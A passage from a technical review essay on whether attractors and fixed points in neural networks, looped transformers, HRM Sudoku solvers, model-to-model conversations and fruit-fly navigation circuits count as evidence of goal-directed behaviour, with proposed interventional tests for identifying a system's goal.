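The 2025 paper describes the Sokoban agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly by generating several plans, predicting their value and choosing the best. Its probes found no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 paper found rival plans and a mechanism that selects between them, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the path channels works much like a value. But this "value" does not account for route length, which the training reward penalizes.

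Finding that the plan is an attractor wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the state could settle under either description. Better evidence of a goal is that backward paths start at the targets and that editing the plan changes the moves. The agent's endpoint also depends on where the targets are, since it solves levels with different arrangements. But the agent receives those locations in the picture at every tick, so a fixed-point search with one frozen picture would miss their influence, just as it would miss the influence of g when g is a constant input.

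It is less clear which variable inside the network acts as the target. Eight channels mainly mark the locations of targets, but some also mark boxes or the agent. When the 2024 team used a probe to change which target came next, the agent acted accordingly in at most 13.2 per cent of cases. The probe may have been poor, since it predicted the next target much less accurately than the box probe predicted box movements.

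### Plans as stable patterns in models of the brain

Stability would add to the explanation of how the Sokoban network plans, but that explanation already works without it. Some theories of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, instead explain planning as settling into a stable state. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most explicit of these theories. In its model, called a space-time attractor, separate groups of neurons represent separate moments in the future. Each group represents every place the animal might be at that moment, and the connections between groups reflect which places the animal can reach from which others.

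For example, a network can plan a path through a corridor with three places, A, B and C, over three moments, 0, 1 and 2. It has nine units, one for each place at each moment. If the animal is at A at moment 0 and there will be a reward at C at moment 2, the unit for "B at moment 1" receives support from both the start and the reward, because B is one step from A and one step from C. The unit for "A at moment 1" receives support only from the start, and the unit for "C at moment 1" only from the reward. If the units for each moment compete, the network settles into a single stable state that represents the animal's whole path from A to B to C.

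The model is retargetable through its input. Moving the reward during a trial changes the input, and the network then settles into a different path with the same connections. The plan specifies a path, whereas the stored number g in system B specified only an endpoint. The drawback is that the network needs a unit for each place at each moment, so planning 10 steps ahead among 100 places takes 1,100 units, including 100 for the present moment.

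Jensen and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on planning tasks. The networks developed separate subspaces (sets of directions in the state space) for different future moments, and after a disturbance they behaved much like attractor networks. They differed from the theory in some ways, such as having connections between moments far apart in time and handling less valuable paths differently after a disturbance.

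In comments that the journal eLife published alongside *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, two reviewers questioned how much the attractors explain. The first pointed out that the trained networks ran for very few steps and that their units were slow compared with the task. Attractor networks normally have to sustain a pattern for a long time, and a slow unit can hold its activity briefly without any attractor. The second asked whether a plan would persist without its external input. If it wouldn't, the input is helping to maintain the plan.

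This second objection is less serious for the question of goals than it looks, because a plan that disappears when the goal input disappears could still be goal-directed, just as a room stops heading for 20 degrees when someone turns the thermostat down. Another objection from the first reviewer is more serious. The reward input specifies both a place and a future time, and working out when the animal could collect the reward is itself part of planning. If the input already contains most of the sequence, the network may only be cleaning it up. In the corridor, the input leaves out the middle step, so the network does have to supply that step. A demanding test would provide only the final reward of a much longer route and check whether the network could fill in all the steps leading to it.

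The second reviewer also doubted that the trained networks' structure was specific to planning, since networks trained on tasks of fixed length often develop activity that tracks time. Comparing the planning networks with networks trained only to remember a given sequence of the same length would help to test this.

Other models use attractors for different parts of planning. In *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?* (2021), a stable peak of activity represents only the current position, not the plan. Planning begins when neurons for the desired position become active and send waves through the network, and these waves interact with the peak when they reach it. The waves resemble the Sokoban network's backward paths. In *Attractor Network Dynamics Enable Preplay and Rapid Path Planning in Maze-like Environments*, an attractor network generates a route between any two places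 from a representation of the goal alone, and the route is a movement through the state space rather than a single point in it.

The set of attractors can change during a task. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) describes an earlier model by Katori and colleagues in which connections strengthen and weaken over tens to thousands of milliseconds, reorganizing the attractors while the model plans. If a search for attractors held the connection strengths fixed instead of treating them as part of the state, it would find only the attractors that exist at that moment.

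### Optimizers that rediscovered momentum

Fixed-point analysis has explained much more in learned optimizers. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, using the gradient, which measures how the training error changes with each parameter. People usually write the rule by hand. A common one, called momentum, keeps a running total of recent gradients:

v(k+1) = β · v(k) + g(k)

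Here g is the gradient at step k and v is the total. With β = 0.9, a gradient still has 35 per cent of its original influence after ten steps.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, replaced the handwritten rule with a recurrent network. The network receives the gradient for one parameter, updates its state, and outputs a change to that parameter. They trained such optimizers for four problems: fitting a straight-line model, finding the bottom of a curved valley, training a network to classify images, and training another to classify points. The largest had 82,250 parameters. The learned optimizers had lower average error over a training run than three standard optimizers, each of which used the best of 2,500 combinations of settings.

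To find out how, the researchers set the gradient to zero and minimized the same function q that Sussillo and Barak had used. In three of the four problems, the optimizer's state always converged to a single fixed point. They then linearized the network there and rewrote its state in terms of the eigenvectors. Each component follows

vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼ · vⱼ(k) + αⱼ · g(k) + constant

This is momentum, where βⱼ is the eigenvalue's magnitude and the learning rate αⱼ sets how strongly the gradient counts. Usually one or two directions accounted for most of the optimizer's behavior. In some of the optimizers, the eigenvalue exactly matched the best setting for ordinary momentum, and the performance exactly matched that of momentum with that setting. The agreement is convincing because it links the eigenvalues to a known algorithm and a measured result, not only to a shape in the state space.

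The path to the fixed point was also useful, because it gave the optimizer a learning-rate schedule, a planned change in the size of its steps. In two problems, the state followed a particular path to the fixed point even when every gradient was zero, and the optimizer's sensitivity to gradients changed along the way. The path ran at right angles to the direction that determines the output, so moving along it changed the parameters only when a gradient arrived. A list of fixed points alone would not have revealed the schedule.

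Searching for fixed points only at zero gradient would also have missed how the optimizers adapt to large gradients. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at a range of other values, they found one attractor for each, arranged in an S-shaped curve. Large gradients push the state towards the ends of this curve, where the optimizer takes smaller steps for a given gradient. Standard optimizers such as RMSProp produce a similar effect in a different way. The researchers identified a fourth technique, limiting the effect of very large gradients, by plotting the optimizer's output against its input, without needing fixed points. They acknowledge that they lack a full account of how these mechanisms fit together.

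An optimizer clearly works towards an outcome, but its own fixed point doesn't reveal which one. Suppose the best value of a parameter x is c, and the gradient is x − c. Momentum with β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1 gives

v(k+1) = 0.9 · v(k) + x(k) − c

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1 · v(k+1)

With the gradient held at zero, the optimizer has one fixed point, v = 0, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, whatever c is. When the parameter x is included, the system has a fixed point at x = c and v = 0. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i, with a magnitude of about 0.95, so x overshoots c before settling there. If c changes from 3 to 5, x moves to 5, but v returns to 0.

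## Can the method be applied to reasoning and language models?

Most language models are transformers, and an ordinary transformer has no recurrent state like the Sokoban agent's. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists once through a stack of layers. Every layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at each step:

x(n+1) = Fₙ(x(n))

The layers do not share a single rule whose fixed points an analyst could look for. A state that layer 10 leaves unchanged may change at layer 11, and the process stops at the last layer in any case. An analyst can still calculate each layer's Jacobian and multiply the Jacobians to see how a small change spreads.

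The only loop in a standard transformer language model runs through the text it writes. After each pass, the model adds a token and reads the longer text again. If we treat the text as the state, the state never repeats, because the text keeps growing. The next token is also usually drawn at random from a fixed vocabulary, so the state can't change by the small amounts that linearization requires. Fixed-point analysis therefore needs either a different kind of transformer or an experiment in which each new text replaces the last one.

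### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers again and again. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, define it in three parts. Some opening layers turn the text into a state h(0), the block then updates this state t times, and some closing layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. The middle part follows

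h(t+1) = Φ(h(t))

This is an ordinary transformer when it runs one pass and a recurrent network when it runs more. In the recurrent case, a state with h\* = Φ(h\*) is a true fixed point. The state covers every position in the text, so a prompt of 100 tokens with 2,000 numbers each gives a state of 200,000 numbers.

Many looped models also feed the original text back in at every pass, which is called input injection. The text is then a constant input, so different prompts can have different fixed points. Without injection, the text only sets the starting state, and Φ is the same for every prompt of a given length. A model like that with a single attractor would eventually give the same answer to every question, so a useful one must have many attractors or stop before it settles.

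Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, used 256 school mathematics problems to test whether four looped models settle. The models were Huginn, Parcae, Ouro and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They measured how far each layer's state was from its value on the 128th pass. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama got close to that value within a few passes, while Ouro, the only one without input injection, kept drifting.

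This distance has to be zero on the 128th pass whatever the model does. Even a state that moved one unit per pass in a straight line would be 127 units away after the first pass and 1 unit away after the 127th. The evidence for settling is that the distance falls early and then stays small. Blayney and colleagues also report that a small minority of tokens never reach a fixed point.

When the whole block reaches a fixed point, the output of each layer inside it also settles at a fixed value, which can differ from layer to layer. Suppose a block's first layer turns x into x/2 + 1 and its second layer halves the result. The whole block turns x into x/4 + 1/2, which has a fixed point at 2/3. At that fixed point, the state is 4/3 after the first layer and returns to 2/3 after the second, so it keeps changing between layers but is the same at the end of every pass. Blayney and colleagues found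 the same pattern in the models that settled, whose states trace a closed path through the layers on each pass. Once that path stops changing, so do the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and further passes repeat the same computation.

To explain why input injection helps, they write the update as

x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · e + R

where e is the injected text and R contains everything nonlinear. The spectral radius of A is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. Without injection, A leaves the state unchanged and has a radius of exactly 1. In three language models converted into looped ones, the radius was 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52. They also calculated 0.24 for Huginn, but this equation doesn't describe Huginn, because Huginn rescales its state as it goes.

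A is only part of the Jacobian, because R also depends on the state. For example, x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + tanh(x(t)) has a linear part of 0.5, but its full slope at zero is 1.5, so zero is unstable. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) shows that this happens in trained networks. Each network's linear part was designed to have a spectral radius of 0.90, but the largest eigenvalue of the full Jacobian could reach or pass 1.

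A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues gives better evidence that the linear part matters. They trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in this radius, using at most 16 passes, and then ran them for up to 128. The model's state and predictions stayed steady with a radius of 0.25, but with a radius of 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

### Settling and succeeding

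A looped model can settle without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers and varied where the network rescales its activity. When the rescaling excluded the running state, that state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When the rescaling included the running state, the state stayed bounded but converged to attractors that gave wrong sums.

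Their remedy, STARS, adds a penalty during training for a large spectral radius and varies the number of passes. On addition, the network then settled at a fixed point and stayed 100 per cent accurate however long it ran. On Ouro the improvement was only partial. These are the percentages of school mathematics problems that three versions of the model solved:

| Version of Ouro | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
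|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.88 | 75.21 | 58.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.04 | 80.06 | 60.05 |
| STARS | 75.89 | 81.96 | 74.45 |

The STARS version still lost 7.5 points between four and eight passes, although its training included runs of up to 16. If it has a useful fixed point for these problems, it hasn't settled there by the fourth pass. The penalty is also only a rough guide to stability, because it estimates the radius from a single step of calculation at the model's current state.

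Large looped models may not repeat their layers enough times to reach a fixed point. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a language model with 20 billion parameters that applies each layer just twice in a row before moving to the next. They chose two because every extra repetition adds computation to training, and the benefit per repetition falls quickly after the second. If each application halved the state's distance to a fixed point, a quarter of the original distance would remain after two. As with the Continuous Thought Machine, the state would be heading towards the fixed point but would stop before reaching it.

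Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, instead make settling part of the design. Their model, FPRM, solves puzzles by looping until its state almost stops changing. For some inputs the state circled the fixed point without reaching it, so they added damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to its new value:

z(t+1) = η · f(z(t)) + (1 − η) · z(t)

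Damping, which stopped the one-unit network with w = −2 from alternating, turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 − η + ηλ. With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.2 becomes −0.1, so the alternation dies out, but an eigenvalue of 1.2 becomes 1.1, which is still unstable. Damping can therefore turn an unstable fixed point into an attractor, so a list of attractors is incomplete without the value of η.

The oscillation may also be part of how the network finds the answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found the slowest oscillating direction near correct solutions in FPRM. They removed the state's component in that direction once and then let the network run normally. The state settled about a quarter sooner, close to the speedup predicted from the Jacobian, and the answer stayed the same. But when they kept suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized,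 the network solved fewer puzzles.

Park and Rusch tested FPRM on hard Sudoku puzzles. It always halted, but 8.9 per cent of the time it halted on a wrong answer. They designed an alternative that ignores one kind of harmless rotation when checking whether the state has settled. The alternative halted on 98 per cent of puzzles and was wrong in 0.1 per cent of those cases.

Networks that perform equally well can also settle in different ways. Kim trained tiny looped transformers to report whether a number was positive or negative, sometimes after the number had disappeared. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights all reached perfect accuracy. In five, evidence against the current decision made that decision's fixed point merge with a saddle and vanish, as the lower attractor of the one-unit network did when the input passed 0.533. In another, the fixed point survived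 but became unstable, and the network's state circled it. One more kept both decision states at every input Kim tried, and the other three had only one stable state to begin with.

The first type causes a predictable delay. If the evidence is only ε above the level at which the fixed point vanishes, the state moves slowly through the region where the fixed point used to be (its "ghost"), which takes a time proportional to 1/√ε. The problems still unsolved after N passes are those with ε below some multiple of 1/N², so doubling the number of passes leaves about a quarter as many unsolved. The measured fractions agreed with this prediction. A limit on the number of passes would therefore end some trials while the state was still moving towards the right answer.

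### A Sudoku network that settles on wrong answers

The most detailed study of false fixed points concerns the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped network with 27 million parameters. It receives a Sudoku puzzle as a constant input and updates its state up to 16 times. Each update is called a segment, and the network's output after any segment is a filled-in board. After training on many variants of 1,000 very hard puzzles, it solved 55.0 per cent of new ones.

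HRM's training method assumes that correct answers are fixed points. Training has to estimate how a change in a weight θ will move the final state z\*. If z\* is a fixed point of the update F, then in one dimension

dz\*/dθ = (∂F/∂θ) / (1 − λ)

where λ is the slope of F at z\*. HRM's designers dropped the denominator, which saves tracing the calculation back through every segment. That is a good approximation when λ is near zero. With λ = 0.9, the true effect is ten times the estimate.

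Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the assumption on very easy puzzles, made by hiding one row or a single cell of a completed board. HRM often found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It stayed with the correct answer on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles. Occasionally it never found the answer even with one cell missing, which is possible because nothing in its design stops it from overwriting the given digits.

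On hard puzzles, by contrast, HRM kept a correct answer once it had found one. Each puzzle is a different constant input, so stability on one is weak evidence of stability on another. Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the lack of nearly finished puzzles in HRM's training. When they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in, those failures disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

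The remaining failures look different. Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state on the two directions in which it varied most, and sorted the paths by eye into four modes:

| Mode | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | Correct |
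| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

In a non-trivial success, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments and then suddenly falls to zero. The average error over many puzzles falls smoothly only because the sudden drops come at different times. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, meaning that it goes to the first fixed point it meets rather than gradually improving its answer.

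For one puzzle, the network was started from many states on a plane containing a correct fixed point and a false one. Runs that started nearer the correct point reached it in one or two segments, while those that started nearer the false point stayed there for a long and variable time, and some never left.

HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a state inside an attractor's basin cannot leave it while the input stays the same. If the state stayed near a false "fixed point" for a while and then reached the solution, that point must have been a saddle or a slow point, or the state was never in its basin. Only the non-trivial failures can involve false attractors, and even in those cases the network might have reached the solution with more steps.

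Results from a related network suggest that many of these failures are temporary. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to HRM. It solved 86.0 per cent of the hard Sudoku puzzles in its usual number of steps. When they let it run for up to 6,400 steps and took the answer it scored highest, it solved 98.1 per cent, so most of its earlier failures were temporary.

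Shi and colleagues added random noise to the states of failed runs, and none of those runs recovered. Adding noise at the very start of a run led to correct solutions for some of the same puzzles, but its effect dropped sharply after two steps.

Changing the input did help. Shi and colleagues wrote a tentative digit into an empty cell of the puzzle, which gave the network a different update rule. In one example, the false state had been changing by about two parts in ten million per step. With the extra digit, it changed by 22.5 per cent in a single step, and the network then reached the correct solution. For smaller networks that solve 4-by-4 puzzles, they gave computer-assisted proofs that gradually changing the input can make a false attractor merge with an unstable fixed point and vanish. They raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 99.7 per cent by searching over tentative digits and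 equivalent versions of each puzzle, restarting the network each time.

Ren and Liu's best result also relies on many restarts. They made several versions of each puzzle by relabelling the digits (every 1 becomes a 4, for example), ran them through ten copies of HRM saved at different stages of training, and took a majority vote. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent. Each run still has false fixed points, but different runs get stuck on different puzzles.

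### Does the network pursue a proxy for the solution?

Ren and Liu suggest that the false fixed points are local optima of a simple score, the number of rule conflicts on the board:

E = the sum of max(0, n − 1) over every digit in every row, column and box

where n is how often the digit appears there. A legal board scores 0. If HRM worked by reducing E, it would have something like a proxy goal, and its wrong answers would be places where the proxy stops improving.

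This score does have local optima. Swapping a 5 and a 7 in the same row and box of a solved board leaves that row and box complete, but two columns now each contain a repeated digit, so E is 2. Correcting one of the two cells raises E to 3, and then correcting the other brings it to 0. A method that changed one cell at a time and never let E rise would be stuck at 2.

Ren and Liu found a similar shape in HRM. For the puzzle with two rival fixed points, they calculated E for the boards the network would output from states across the plane. The false fixed point was in a shallow dip, and E rose slightly along the straight line from there to the correct one before dropping to 0. They call it "premature" to say that HRM actually optimizes this score.

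That caution is right, because a network could produce the same dip without using E. HRM's training rewards correct boards, so its wrong boards will tend to be nearly legal. Moving the state away from a fixed point will often garble the board and create more conflicts. We should therefore expect a dip around a false fixed point, however the state got there.

Three other facts count against the idea that HRM minimizes E:

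- E ignores the digits given in the puzzle. Any of the roughly 6.7 × 10²¹ legal boards scores 0, so a network that only minimized E would have no reason to prefer the board that solves the puzzle.
- On easy puzzles, the original HRM often reached a correct board, where E is as low as it can be, and then left it.
- Relabelling the digits doesn't change the number of conflicts, yet it often changes whether HRM gets stuck. Something other than E must affect where the state goes, even if it is only the starting point.

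A better candidate would also penalize overwriting the given digits. But each of these puzzles has exactly one solution, so only the correct board would get a perfect score. A network that got stuck while minimizing this score would have the right goal but a poor method of reaching it. Showing that HRM had a different goal would require cases where the proxy's best answer differs from the correct solution and the network reaches the proxy's answer.

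Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, criticize Ren and Liu for not testing whether the features they identified cause anything. This is true of the conflict count, but the criticism is slightly unfair because Ren and Liu did intervene by starting the network from chosen states. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to read from HRM's state whether each cell was part of a row, column or box conflict, and the probes were right about 88 per cent of the time. Removing the directions that the probes used did no more harm than removing random directions.

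HRM's state therefore contains information about conflicts, but the network doesn't seem to depend on the directions a probe uses to find it. The probe's 88 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common conflicts are. If 85 per cent of cells had none, always answering "no" would score 85 per cent. Removing a few directions also can't rule out that the network uses information about conflicts that is spread across many more. In a further test, deleting the 50 most active features found by another method lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. So these methods didn't find a small set of features that HRM relies on to solve Sudoku.

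Rodrigues and Kang had clearer results when they intervened on larger parts of the state. HRM's state has a slow-changing part and a faster one. Setting the slow part to zero at every segment reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3 points. Replacing it with the slow part from a different puzzle moved the output towards that puzzle's constraints. They conclude that the slow part holds a solution that the network improves step by step. Their evidence may not rule out guessing, though, because it comes from averages over puzzles, and Ren and Liu had already found that averages look gradual even when individual puzzles are solved suddenly.

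In system B's terms, the slow part of HRM behaves more like x, the quantity that moves, than like g, the target. The network receives the puzzle again at every segment, so the puzzle could serve as a g outside the network. The evidence so far shows that HRM's errors resemble local optima of a conflict score, but not that the network pursues that score.

The false attractors are also a warning about using persistence as a sign of a goal. In the runs that Shi and colleagues disturbed with noise of several strengths, the network stayed with a wrong board. By Nagel's test of persistence, that board would be the network's goal for the puzzle.

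### Attractors in generated text

An ordinary transformer can still form part of a dynamical system if an experimenter feeds its output back as the next input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, researchers asked a range of models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each new text replaced the previous one, so the state didn't keep growing. The texts soon settled into short cycles of the same few wordings. These cycles appeared across models, prompts and text lengths, and they largely persisted when the researchers changed the sampling settings or even switched models between rounds.

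If a model always chooses its most likely token and the texts stay below a certain length, there are only finitely many possible texts, so one must eventually repeat. The experiment also shows that the cycles are short and start early, which the limit on possible texts doesn't explain by itself. One possible reason is that paraphrasing is nearly reversible. If a model tends to replace "big" with "large" and "large" with "big", two rounds restore the original text. The instruction in every round is only to rephrase the text, and this explanation doesn't require the model to aim for the cycle.

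Conversations between two copies of a model have a more striking end state. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes the model's tests and behaviour, called it a "spiritual bliss attractor". According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the conversations began with a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another copy of the model.

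*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in models from several companies. It converts every message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and follows each conversation through the resulting space. Conversations by the same model started in one region and ended in another, and the end regions of different models overlapped only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the conversations to six ordered phases. The last two were spiritual or meditative convergence and a reduction to symbols. Conversations by four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself) reached these last two phases before the halfway point and stayed there, while other conversations never reached them. The scale measures progress toward only one end state, so it can't show whether the other conversations shared a different one.

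"Attractor" is a loose description here. The full state is the whole transcript, which grows with every message, so only a summary of the latest messages converges. Two conversations with very different histories could be in the same region of meaning, and might later diverge because of those histories. To show that the region attracts conversations, an experimenter would have to push them out of it and see whether they came back.

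Even a real attractor would be weak evidence of a goal, because small habits can add up. Suppose w measures how mystical a message is, from 0 to 1, and every reply goes a tenth of the remaining way to 1:

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1 · (1 − w(t))

A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after 10 messages and 0.96 after 30. This is a discrete version of system A, whose endpoint resulted from its weights, not from a stored target. Each speaker only has to agree with the last message and go slightly further. A model trained to be warm and agreeable might do that in any conversation, and when both speakers do it, neither restrains the other.

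The end state is also a property of the two models and their instructions together, just as the steering agent's stable heading was a property of the agent and its surroundings. The same model may reach a different end state when it talks with a human user or has a definite task. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* shows how much the instructions can matter. When prompted to keep attending to their own processing, models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families regularly described having experiences. The paper also calls this an attractor, but the prompts had already introduced the topic.

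Agreement between models from different companies also doesn't indicate a shared goal, since they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training to be helpful. If a common end state were enough to establish a goal, we would also have to say that the models in the paraphrasing experiment had the goal of alternating between a few versions of the same paragraph.

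## Which tests could turn a dynamical pattern into evidence of a goal?

A network can keep returning to one state without working towards anything, as HRM did when it settled on wrong Sudoku boards. To find out whether a stable pattern is part of a goal, researchers have to change things and see what follows. Experiments on flies and artificial agents suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Find a candidate target variable, which should differ when the system heads for different outcomes but stay the same when something pushes the system off course. This rules out variables that only track the system's present condition.
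2. Change the variable and check whether the end state moves by the predicted amount. If it does, the variable is not just a by-product of the behaviour, and the weights alone do not fix the endpoint as they did in system A.
3. Push the system off course, then block its usual route. A system that still arrives is not replaying a fixed sequence of movements.
4. Repeat the test in new environments that separate things that always occurred together in training. This rules out targets that only happened to coincide with the real one.
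5. Train a second network that has to remember the same information but has nothing to reach. Any pattern that both networks share could come from the memory alone.

### The fly's compass

The fruit fly is the best biological model for these tests, because researchers can record, activate and silence the cells involved. A fly will walk hundreds of body lengths in one direction, at a seemingly arbitrary angle to a landmark. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this behaviour in flies held in place on a floating ball. As a fly turned, a bright bar moved around it, as the sun would appear to.

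A ring of cells called EPG neurons acts as the fly's compass. The ring has one patch of high activity, or "bump". According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the bump moves round the ring as the fly turns, even in darkness, and persists when the fly stops, as it would in a ring attractor. Ságodi and colleagues' six-unit network was a model of this compass.

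An analyst could easily mistake the compass bump for a goal signal, because it stays in one place while the fly walks straight and returns there whenever the fly corrects a wrong turn. To separate heading from goal, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, which changed the fly's apparent heading but presumably not the direction in which it was trying to walk. On average, the compass bump moved by about 90 degrees (14 trials, five flies), while the bump in another group of cells, FC2 neurons, stayed where it was (17 trials, seven flies).

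The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly later turned back to its old heading. This is a reasonable way to locate a goal signal, but it doesn't show how often flies correct their course. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, made similar jumps while recording from cells involved in steering. They counted 157 of 701 90-degree jumps and 91 of 624 180-degree jumps as corrected. They suggest that the brain can turn down the inputs to these cells, for example when the fly is exploring. An uncorrected push is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goal.

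### Moving the goal and moving the compass

Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two sites. If the position of the bump of FC2 activity specifies the goal, switching between these sites should change the fly's heading by about 173 degrees. In 16 flies, the average change was 166 degrees. Ten control flies, whose FC2 cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, showed no such change. The close match between the predicted and measured angles is stronger evidence than a turn alone, because many kinds of stimulation might make a fly turn.

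In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) moved the compass bump by stimulating cells that normally signal to the compass how fast the fly is turning. The flies usually turned in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest path, and in 40 per cent of trials the bump returned to its original position.

Moving the compass can also change where the fly ends up. Suppose the compass reads θ + e, where θ is the true heading and e is a lasting error. The steering equation from the section on trained agents then becomes

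θ′ = −sin(θ + e − g)

The fly settles where the compass reading equals the goal, so its true heading is the goal minus the compass error, g − e. With a goal of 90 degrees and an error of 30 degrees, the fly faces 60 degrees while its compass reads 90. If the experimenter instead moves the goal to 120 degrees and adds no compass error, the heading and the reading both settle at 120.

Changing either the goal or the compass reading changes the outcome, so step two alone cannot distinguish a target from a faulty sensor. For example, a thermostat will keep a room two degrees too cold if its thermometer reads two degrees too high. The experimenter also has to watch the variable after changing it. If it is the compass reading, the fly's turning brings it back to its old value, whereas a changed goal stays at its new value and the compass reading comes to match it.

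### How the fly compares the two angles

A third group of cells, the PFL3 neurons, receives both signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the activity of each cell as

f(cos(H − H₀) + d · cos(G − G₀))

Here H is the heading, G is the goal, H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal that excite the cell most, and d is the relative strength of the goal input. The function f turns the summed input into a firing rate. The model fit the cells' average responses with an R² of 0.95.

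The 24 PFL3 cells form 12 pairs, with one cell in each pair promoting right turns and the other left turns. Both cells in a pair receive the same goal input, but their preferred headings differ. To see how they produce a turn, suppose that the preferred goals are evenly spaced around the circle, that the preferred headings lie an angle s to either side of them, and that f squares its input. Adding up the cells on each side gives

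right turns: constant + 12d · cos(H − G + s)

left turns: constant + 12d · cos(H − G − s)

If angles increase to the right, the difference is

right − left = −24d · sin(s) · sin(H − G)

This has the same form as the steering equation, so the circuit turns the fly towards G from either side. The function f must be nonlinear because if the cells only added their two inputs, the total on each side would be zero at every heading, and the fly would have no signal to steer by.

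The signal is also zero at the unstable heading directly opposite the goal, so a fly could linger there. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn fast there, and they identified another group of cells, PFL2, that could explain why. PFL2 cells were least active when a fly faced its goal and most active when it faced the opposite way. Stimulating them made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and slowed their forward walking. The cells appear to strengthen turns without setting their direction, which moves the fly away from the unstable heading.

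Interventions on the PFL3 cells support the model. Activating them on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side, although the flies did not turn in 8 per cent of trials. Activating a similar type of cell, PFL1, did not have this effect. Mussells Pires and colleagues also taught flies to keep walking in a direction from which wind had been blowing. When the researchers silenced about ten of the PFL3 cells, the flies could hold roughly one fewer of the six directions tested, about as the model predicted.

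### Where the goal is stored

The FC2 cells signal the goal but may not store it. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw the FC2 bump sometimes drift while the fly's longer-term goal did not appear to change. They suggest that the fly might store the goal in the strengths of the synaptic connections between neurons or in a chemical signal inside the cells. If so, a search for fixed points in neural activity would find the compass's ring attractor but could miss the stored goal.

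A fly's memory of its preferred direction can last much longer than a single walk. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept individual flies in virtual reality for at least two weeks. Many walked tens to hundreds of metres in a preferred direction, repeatedly correcting for rotations of the scene. They walked in circles when the visual cue was removed, but returned to the same direction when it was restored twelve hours later. Continuous activity in a ring of neurons could in principle last that long, but a change in synapses seems more likely.

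If an artificial network changes its own connection strengths, an analyst who treats them as fixed could likewise mistake a stored target for an unchanging endpoint like system A's.

### Following a smell

*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siciliano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same circuit in a different task. Flies followed one edge of a virtual corridor that smelled of vinegar, repeatedly walking out into clean air and coming back. Outside the corridor, they had no sensory cues to its location.

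In six flies, the FC2 bump pointed towards the edge of the smell several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing either the FC2 cells or the compass cells made flies worse at returning. But inside the smell, the bump followed the fly's current heading, so an analyst who recorded only there could have mistaken it for a second compass.

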